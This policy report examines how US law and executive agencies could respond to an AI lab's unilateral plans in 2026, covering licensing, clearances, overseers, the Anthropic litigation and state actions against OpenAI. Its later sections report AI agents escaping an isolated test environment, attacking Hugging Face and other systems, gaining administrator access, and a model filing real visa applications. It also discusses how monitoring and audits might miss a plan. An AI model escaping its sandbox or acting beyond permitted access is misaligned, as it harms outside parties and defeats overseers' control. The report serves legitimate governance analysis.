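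Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But Trump can veto a bill, and he has resisted anything that might slow the industry (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing before release, The Standard reports. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Exposure of a plot against American companies could plausibly win those votes or persuade Trump to sign, though a plot against Chinese data centres might not.

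Congress might prefer a licensing law to improvised orders even if no lab had been caught planning unilateral action. After the Commerce Department's sudden order against Anthropic's models in June, LawAI argued that the episode showed the need for a transparent and legally sound system. LawAI called the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, because it wanted the law to leave states more of their powers and give federal officials somewhat stronger ones.

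### Would licensing violate the First Amendment?

A lab could challenge a licensing law as a restriction on speech. Mark and Scher, one of whom works at MIRI, think a carefully written law would survive. They expect courts to protect the algorithms people write to train models as speech, because engineers read and discuss them. They think this protection probably wouldn't cover the weights, which are instructions to a machine.

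There is little case law on whether requiring a licence for software violates free-speech protections. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption software online. An appeals panel treated his source code as expression in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion and never settled the issue. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software counts as speech. Reason (2025) calls the free-speech protections of AI companies "legally ambiguous".

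Critics argue that nobody can separate a language model's function from its expression, because its function is to produce text. They add that compulsory safety tests would push companies to retrain their models, which could change their output on politics or any other subject. Mark and Scher reply that the tests target dangerous conduct, such as scheming or helping someone build a weapon, and that better understanding of models could reduce the side effects. They concede that the line between speech and conduct is hard to draw when nearly everything a model does starts as text.

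If the First Amendment does apply, a licence is a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. Courts can uphold a licensing scheme if the agency has clear standards, decides promptly, allows judicial review and bears the burden of justifying a refusal. A rule that applies regardless of topic must also be substantially related to an important government interest, and preventing catastrophes would easily qualify as one. A rule against particular content, such as instructions for biological weapons, must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

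Keeping AI research secret would be much harder to defend. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the decision to mean that the government can block publication only if it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. In 1979, a district court did stop a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

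A requirement to license an attack model seems fairly safe from legal challenge, because the government would be regulating a tool for breaking into computers. But if officials revoked a lab's licence over the contingency memo, in which its leaders had written that a pivotal act might one day be justified, the lab could argue that they were punishing an opinion. Congress could avoid much of this problem by tying licences to capabilities, security and internal use.

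Mark and Scher think slow rulemaking is a bigger obstacle to licensing than free speech. Courts expect clear authority from Congress on questions this important, and an agency usually has to publish a draft rule and consider comments on it. AI models could change a lot before the rule took effect.

### Vetting the staff

Pressure to vet AI researchers was growing before any lab had been exposed. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, after the company found a hidden recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The complaint alleges that he planned to plant more devices, but doesn't explain what he wanted the recordings for. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer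 data. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, called theft of such technology a serious threat to national security.

These are allegations, and the public account doesn't say that a foreign government was involved. But a lab's leaders might discuss a pivotal act in an executive conference room, and a foreign intelligence service that recorded the meeting could learn of the plan before the US government did. After an exposure, officials would have a strong reason to ask who else had been in the building.

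The government might well demand security clearances. An applicant first needs a sponsor, usually an agency or a contractor. For most defence contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates and makes the initial decision, while the Energy Department handles clearances for nuclear secrets and intelligence agencies vet their own people. Officials apply 13 guidelines covering matters such as allegiance, foreign ties, debt, drug use, criminal conduct and the handling of sensitive information, and they resolve any doubt in the government's favour.

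An applicant who is refused a security clearance can do little about it in court. Thomas Egan lost his job at a naval submarine base after the Navy refused him a clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking problems. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing his employment appeal could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether the refusal was right. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that predicting whether someone might leak secrets is a job for the executive branch unless Congress says otherwise. Judges still hear some constitutional claims, though they disagree about how broad this exception is.

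Employees of private contractors get a hearing over their clearances before an administrative judge, largely because of a case brought by William Greene. Greene, an aerospace executive, lost his clearance in the 1950s because of accusations from people he could not question. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such a procedure. But officials can suspend a clearance before the hearing, as they did with J. Robert Oppenheimer in 1953. If every frontier lab required clearances, a suspension could shut someone out of the whole field for months without proof of a crime.

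The government can't currently require security clearances for all private AI research, because officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They could sign classified contracts with a lab, or Congress could pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear-weapons information secret even if a private person thinks of it.

A general clearance rule would seriously damage a workforce with many foreign nationals. Only American citizens can get an ordinary clearance, though the government occasionally grants limited access to non-citizens with rare expertise. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers were not citizens. Nearly all of them would have to change jobs, and many of the other 700 would wait months for a decision. Citizens with close family abroad might wait longer. Some of those affected would be safety researchers, and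 some would take what they knew to labs in other countries.

A citizenship requirement would also restrict more people than export controls do. The engineer in the OpenAI case had been a permanent resident since 2020, according to The AZB's *FBI Arrests Former OpenAI Engineer Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device*, so export controls would not have treated him as a foreign national. The requirement would have excluded him if it covered his job. But Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as a product engineer, and a rule only for people who handle weights or attack models might have missed him. The government would probably start with a narrow rule anyway, because a broad one would cripple the labs it wanted to keep ahead of China.

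Clearances are also poorly designed to catch the people who would plan a pivotal act. A patriotic chief executive who had no debts or foreign relatives and sincerely feared human extinction could pass easily. Clearances would be more useful after the exposure, when officials could suspend the leaders' access and cut them off from classified work. But they could also make a later plan harder to expose, because staff who gave classified details to a journalist would risk prosecution.

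### Who could watch a lab from inside

Standing oversight could find a plan that licensing forms and background checks had missed. How much an overseer sees depends mostly on the law or agreement that created the position.

| Overseer | What they would usually see | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded officials | Sites, staff, tests and computing records, if the law gives them access | Little on their own; their agency could issue an order if it had the power |
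| Court-appointed monitor | Documents and staff within the scope of the court's order | Nothing directly; the monitor can report to the judge, who can enforce the order |
| Board observer | Board papers and meetings, except closed sessions | Nothing; an observer has no vote |
| Outside auditor | Records, staff and systems relevant to the audit | Nothing directly; an auditor can report problems or refuse to approve |

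Embedded officials have the best chance of noticing a problem early. The NRC's resident inspectors, for example, can walk around a nuclear plant without an appointment. An inspector at an AI lab would need to read computing logs, because they couldn't tell what the servers were training by walking past them.

Court-appointed monitors usually arrive after a company has already lost a case or agreed to a settlement. After a judge found in 2013 that Apple had conspired to raise e-book prices, she appointed a monitor to check its antitrust compliance. Apple objected to his fees and his requests to interview executives, and an appeals court let him continue only within the limits of the judge's order. A monitor would be a good way to watch the exposed lab, but its competitors would not have one.

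Buying shares in a company doesn't necessarily give the government even a board observer. Its stake in Intel came without a board seat or information rights, according to a December 2026 opinion article in Observer. The same article reports that Nvidia's board promised in November that a new compliance chief would answer to the board, then a week later made the compliance chief answer to the chief executive as well. An internal officer who depends on the chief executive would be in a poor position to disclose the chief executive's own plan for unilateral action.

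Outside auditors can see much more than board observers, but they mostly check whether the company is keeping its own commitments. The FRONTIER Act would require annual audits at large developers. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess them continuously, including their internal use of models, and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. AP notes that the September White House Accord also includes outside audits but is voluntary. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that models become harder to oversee as they get more powerful.

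An embedded official would have the best chance of catching the foreign-target plan, because the lab would first have to train the model and study the Chinese data centres. The lab could call this defensive security research, so the official would need enough expertise to ask why the work was so specific. A continuous verifier might also notice, but an annual auditor could miss a six-month project. Discovery wouldn't guarantee that anyone stopped the plan, because an official who found it might tell an intelligence agency that wanted the tool.

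The same overseers could catch the domestic-target plan, and they would be less tempted to keep it. If the exposed lab's competitors also had embedded officials, the officials could compare suspicious intrusions across companies. A board observer would learn of either plan only if the lab's leaders brought it to the board, which people planning a crime would be unlikely to do.

None of these arrangements would reliably catch the contingency memo. It would not show up in the computing logs, and auditors would have little reason to look for it. A board observer might see it if the leaders presented it as emergency planning. If the lab was already in trouble, a court-appointed monitor might find it in a document search.

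The memo would most likely be exposed by an employee who had read it and objected. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have protected employees from retaliation for reporting violations of federal AI law, according to DLA Piper, but the sponsors introduced the bill without that section. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public confidentially report a "critical safety incident", but a memo about something nobody has built does not qualify as one.

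## How the US executive used its powers on AI companies in 2026

While Congress debated licences and audits, the executive branch used its existing powers. In 2026 it blacklisted Anthropic, asked the company to limit who could use one of its models, and forced it to withdraw two others. Officials also threatened the rest of the industry and reportedly looked for a way to pressure the board of the chipmaker Nvidia.

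### The February ultimatum

Until early 2026 Anthropic was a trusted military supplier. American intelligence and defence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not regard those limits as a security risk at the time, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

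The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude's use and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

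On 24 February defence secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would ever have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and every other agency, or he might instead use the DPA to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

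Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation on social media the same day and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced a Pentagon deal that he later admitted was "definitely rushed", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the Pentagon* (2026).

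Hegseth then signed his formal determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove all Anthropic products from Pentagon systems within 180 days. The government never used the DPA, so no court had to decide whether the government could use it to force a lab to supply a model without its usual restrictions.

### One company, two court rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws, which is why Anthropic could win in one court and lose in another. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, is a defence procurement law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary". The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers tampering by "any person". Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls the 2018 act rarely used and notes that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement.

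Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, handled the challenge under the 2018 act, and on 8 April it refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtained AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By mid-April Anthropic could work with other agencies but not get Pentagon contracts.

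Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of them had been taken. In it, Michael assumed that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after the Pentagon installed it. The government later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, largely because of what the company had told the press.

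Lin also compared the government's claims with its behaviour. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to declare it essential under the DPA. Straight after the announcements, the Pentagon was still negotiating with the company and told it "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes that she refused the government's request for a short pause before her order took effect.

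The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the decision depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulated the product's design and operation by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that under the 2018 act it didn't matter whether the company meant any harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", limited the law to hostile or deceptive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced a restriction officials disliked.

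| Issue | Judge Lin, under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, under 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

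The two courts disagreed about the facts as well as the statutes. Lin thought the ban was retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the company's public advocacy couldn't explain the ban, because the Pentagon had tolerated it for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published essays calling for limits. Lin's account of the announcements seems stronger, since Trump and Hegseth openly attacked the company's views. The majority has a better case that the Pentagon would have dropped Anthropic anyway, because the Pentagon had demanded the same clause from every AI supplier.

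The litigation was still going at the end of November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

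Anthropic survived the designation. A lab with as many private customers as it has can do without the Pentagon's business. The company had told the court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but the D.C. Circuit noted that investors reportedly valued it at more than $900 billion by September. On 19 November it went public at almost $2 trillion. Michael said on television the next day that its models were "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

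### The request to hold back Mythos

In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. About 50 companies had access, and Anthropic wanted to raise the number to about 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials worried that the model's abilities could reach the wrong people. They also said Anthropic might lack the computing power to serve more customers as well as the government, which Anthropic denied. The article's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

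No law authorised the request. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that Anthropic could in theory have ignored it, and that the government could only threaten to make a bad relationship worse. That threat was serious in the spring of 2026 because the government had blacklisted Anthropic two months earlier and was defending the decision in court, and because some of the company's best prospective customers were government agencies. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

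Officials can make a request like this in a phone call, without writing down a legal theory or defining how dangerous a model has to be. If the company agrees, there is no order for a court to review. But the company can stop cooperating whenever it likes. In this case any delay was short, because by June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a related model with added safeguards, to the general public.

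Parts of the government also worked against each other. Platformer describes one group of officials phasing out Anthropic's models over six months while another tried to get Mythos into more agencies. The Next Web reports that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve were quietly encouraging banks to test Mythos. The government could easily split the same way if a lab's secret plan were exposed, with agencies that wanted to punish the company arguing against those that had started to rely on it.

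Other labs seem to have understood what the government wanted. Google, Microsoft and xAI soon said they would give it early access to their models through a testing centre at the Commerce Department. They announced this about a month before the June executive order that set up voluntary testing. In June, the government also reportedly asked OpenAI to release a model in stages.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

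The export-control directive of 12 June was much more forceful. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a way to get round the model's safeguards.

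The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from Americans, it switched both models off for everyone. The order thus led to the recall of a product that, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people could use.

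Anthropic complied but objected that the jailbreak was narrow and the risk no greater than with other models already on sale. It had a point about proportionality, since no developer can promise that nobody will ever bypass a model's safeguards. But the fact that other models could find the same simple flaws doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards worked. If users could bypass them for a trivial task, they might also be able to do so for a dangerous one.

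David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, suggested that officials would lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Whether Anthropic could fix it depended on what the government wanted. Blocking one known jailbreak might take a few days, but guaranteeing that no similar one existed would be impossible. The Commerce Department later lifted the directive, apparently without any court having tested whether it was lawful, so labs and officials have no judgment from the episode to guide them in future disputes.

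The directive also hurt allied governments, which were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems and lost access without warning. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". A week before the directive, in NSPM-11, the White House had insisted that no company should be able to disable AI that American forces relied on. Ball called the order "baffling" because the administration was then loosening controls on advanced chip sales to China.

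### Michael's warning and the Nvidia report

By October officials were presenting export controls as a general way to discipline AI companies. Michael, who had also joined Trump's "super intelligence" task force, told an interviewer that the government would use these controls and other executive tools against companies that failed to cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He didn't tie this threat to a particular offence, but it suggests that the officials who would handle an exposed lab saw the June directive as a success they could repeat.

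In November, 11 days after Jensen Huang left Nvidia, Trump phoned into a board meeting as part of the campaign to get him reinstated. The board took Huang back on 23 November.

Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* relays a Washington Post report that Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, considered whether the DPA could help. The act does not let a president choose a company's chief executive. But one of the Post's sources said officials could order Nvidia to shift more production to military projects, which would hurt its profits and share price until the board gave in. A Pentagon official denied the report. The officials don't appear to have issued any such order, so the episode is weak evidence of what the DPA can do and somewhat better evidence of how people in the Pentagon thought about it.

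If the report is accurate, officials were prepared to use a production law to influence a company's leadership, though no law gave them that power directly. They could use the same method to remove someone. If a lab's chief executive had approved a secret attack, the government might send the lab inconvenient military orders until the board replaced him. His lawyers would argue that the orders were a pretext, and Lin's ruling shows that a judge may take that argument seriously, but the board might not want to wait for a court to decide.

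### How quickly courts could intervene

The executive branch moved from an ultimatum to a government-wide ban in three days, and its June letter took effect within hours. Anthropic waited almost four weeks for its first court order against the ban and six months for a final ruling in the same court. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide the other case, and ruled in the government's favour. Courts working at that speed can protect a company's long-term business, but they can do little in the first week after an exposure, when officials would be deciding who got access to the model.

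The government also benefited from having more than one tool. Lin struck down one designation, but the other stayed in force. An exposed lab would have to defeat every order against it to get back to normal.

The government's improvisation hurt its case before Lin, who held the late memo, the contradictory threats and the insulting posts against it. But the D.C. Circuit accepted a hurried process because officials had claimed urgency, and it credited Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. To survive a legal challenge, an administration that learned from both rulings would write down its reasons first, use the broader statute and keep the president from posting about the company's politics.

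### Why an exposed lab would be in a different position

None of these companies was accused of planning to act alone. The government acted against Anthropic because it refused to let the military use its product in two ways. Huang's alleged misconduct did not involve attacking anyone. The government issued the June directive because of what outsiders might do with Fable 5, and nobody suggested that Anthropic itself wanted to use the model as a weapon.

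A leaked plan to destroy other companies' computers would matter most in court. Anthropic won in California because the government could not explain why it expected sabotage, and such a plan would give officials an obvious explanation. The lab could still argue that the procurement laws protect government systems, not data centres in China or a competitor's servers in Texas. But few judges would order the Pentagon to keep trusting software from a company that had secretly built an attack model. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the government wouldn't need to prove that the lab meant to harm the Pentagon.

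The contingency memo is closest to Anthropic's actual situation, because the lab would have written something alarming but not acted on it. The lab's lawyers could cite Lin and argue that the government was punishing an opinion. The government would probably respond by quoting the lab's own public warnings. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports that a Trump-aligned group has already cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI in a brief supporting the Pentagon. A company that had spent years saying its technology could be catastrophic would find it hard to argue that a memo about using that technology was idle talk.

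The 2026 record is also narrow, because the three clearest episodes all involve one lab and one administration, with open personal dislike on both sides. Transformer reports that Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" in April, so some of the government's harshness may reflect politics.

Anthropic was also unusually easy to coerce. It announced its position in advance, offered to help the Pentagon replace it, switched off its models when told to and took its complaints to court. People planning to stop other AI projects without permission might do none of these things. They might hide their model, copy it to computers abroad or attack sooner. The events of 2026 don't show how officials would respond to a lab that ignored their orders.

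## How US authorities responded when labs' agents broke into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents damaged another company's computers, which Anthropic had not done when the government blacklisted it that February. OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that should have isolated them, but about 700 AI agents reached the internet and, without being told to, attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for roughly two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July and later called it a "warning shot" for the world.

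The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but no authority is known to have ordered OpenAI to stop anything after the July attack. Instead, state attorneys general, a senator and consumer regulators responded over about four months.

### Letters and inquiries

By late August, 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI, demanding that it preserve all its records of the attack and protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct. They also told it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show that such testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. All 15 were Republicans, from the president's own party. A letter can't force a company to stop testing, but the demand to keep records has more weight because a company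 that deletes documents after such a warning can face serious penalties in court.

Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in early September. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he asked Sam Altman to respond by 1 October with internal communications, technical details and the reasoning behind the leaders' decisions. OpenAI had published a technical report in late August, and Hawley accused the company of leaving out important details and giving outside investigators too little information. He also asked Altman who is liable when AI goes rogue. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published what it learned.

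A company can ignore a senator's letter, and to compel an answer the Senate would have to issue a subpoena and perhaps ask a court to enforce it. But knowingly giving false answers to a congressional investigation can be a crime, so a lab hiding a plan would risk prosecution if it replied.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, was also conducting an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the probe began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack probably did not prompt it. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, and its cases often end in settlements that require outside assessments for up to 20 years. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that the Securities and Exchange Commission,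 congressional committees and foreign governments were also investigating AI companies more aggressively by October.

### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida was already suing OpenAI when the attack happened. In June its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had accused the company and Altman of hiding ChatGPT's risks from the public, including children, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. On 28 September he filed a 39-page motion in the same lawsuit for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026).

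Much of Uthmeier's evidence came from OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*, he quoted Paul Christiano, a new board member, who saw "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. He also quoted Altman, who had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that humans could keep control of them. Uthmeier wrote that the company had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". A lab planning a pivotal act would probably have written much more damaging statements, because its whole justification would be that frontier AI was about to cause a catastrophe.

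Tom's Hardware doubts that a Florida court could stop OpenAI from training models elsewhere, because the consumer law Uthmeier cited provides for injunctions that apply throughout Florida. The court also had less reason to hurry because OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by the time he filed, after one of its agents got out of a training environment and reached a public chatbot. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* still described the injunction as a request, and no ruling appears to have followed by the end of November.

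### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California also had leverage over OpenAI through a binding agreement on security. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had helped clear the company's restructuring in 2025 after OpenAI signed the agreement. It required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

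Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts the subpoena in October. Bonta complains that in response to the subpoena, OpenAI sent only public information, blog posts, redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and general descriptions of selected incidents.

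He sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, the business OpenAI Group PBC, and up to 100 others whom the state can name later. The state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it tests its models and by letting its agents into other people's systems. It also calls the testing a public nuisance, which is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Neither claim requires California to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack.

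OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR notes is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But the figure is OpenAI's own count of times it lost control, and IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The incidents in the complaint include agents accessing non-public data on Australian government websites and attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

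California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted a violation for each person who received misleading statements. The state also wants a judge to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order it to change its practices. That order would probably matter most, because OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it disobeyed.

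OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the state. It also objected to being singled out. That objection has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta have also found that their agents broke into outside systems. A lab exposed planning unilateral action could make the same objection only if its competitors had been planning attacks too.

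California sued even though its budget benefits greatly from the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this investment helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta asked for safer testing, not an end to frontier development. The money may be one reason, but nuisance suits also commonly aim to stop a harmful practice while letting the business continue.

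At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users when California sued, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Arizona soon opened a criminal investigation.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration asked the companies to police themselves. On 29 September, the day after Florida's motion, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general, and Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.

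Under the Accord, the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking or getting into systems they shouldn't. Each company will have an internal team to check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports from both. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is legally voluntary. Crowell & Moring notes that it leaves legislation for later, saying only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

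These controls mainly cover what models do, but a pivotal act would come from the people running the lab. Monitoring might detect an agent that attacked a competitor against orders, but executives who had ordered the attack could tell the internal team to expect it. Even then, an auditor might find the controls working perfectly. The Accord does give a potential whistleblower one more place to go, since a worried member of the internal team could tell the board committee.

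### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

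Its first case was minor. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The Force told AI developers that they must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility."

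The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its recommendations are therefore due around 12 February 2027. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. They commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

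Hindustan Times reports that, under its charter, the Force will consider whether labs should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. It must also examine the harm that excessive regulation could do. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

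Clayton's public remarks have sounded tougher than the charter. MeriTalk (2026) quotes him on 17 October saying that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". He also said a company cannot avoid responsibility by blaming an autonomous agent: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

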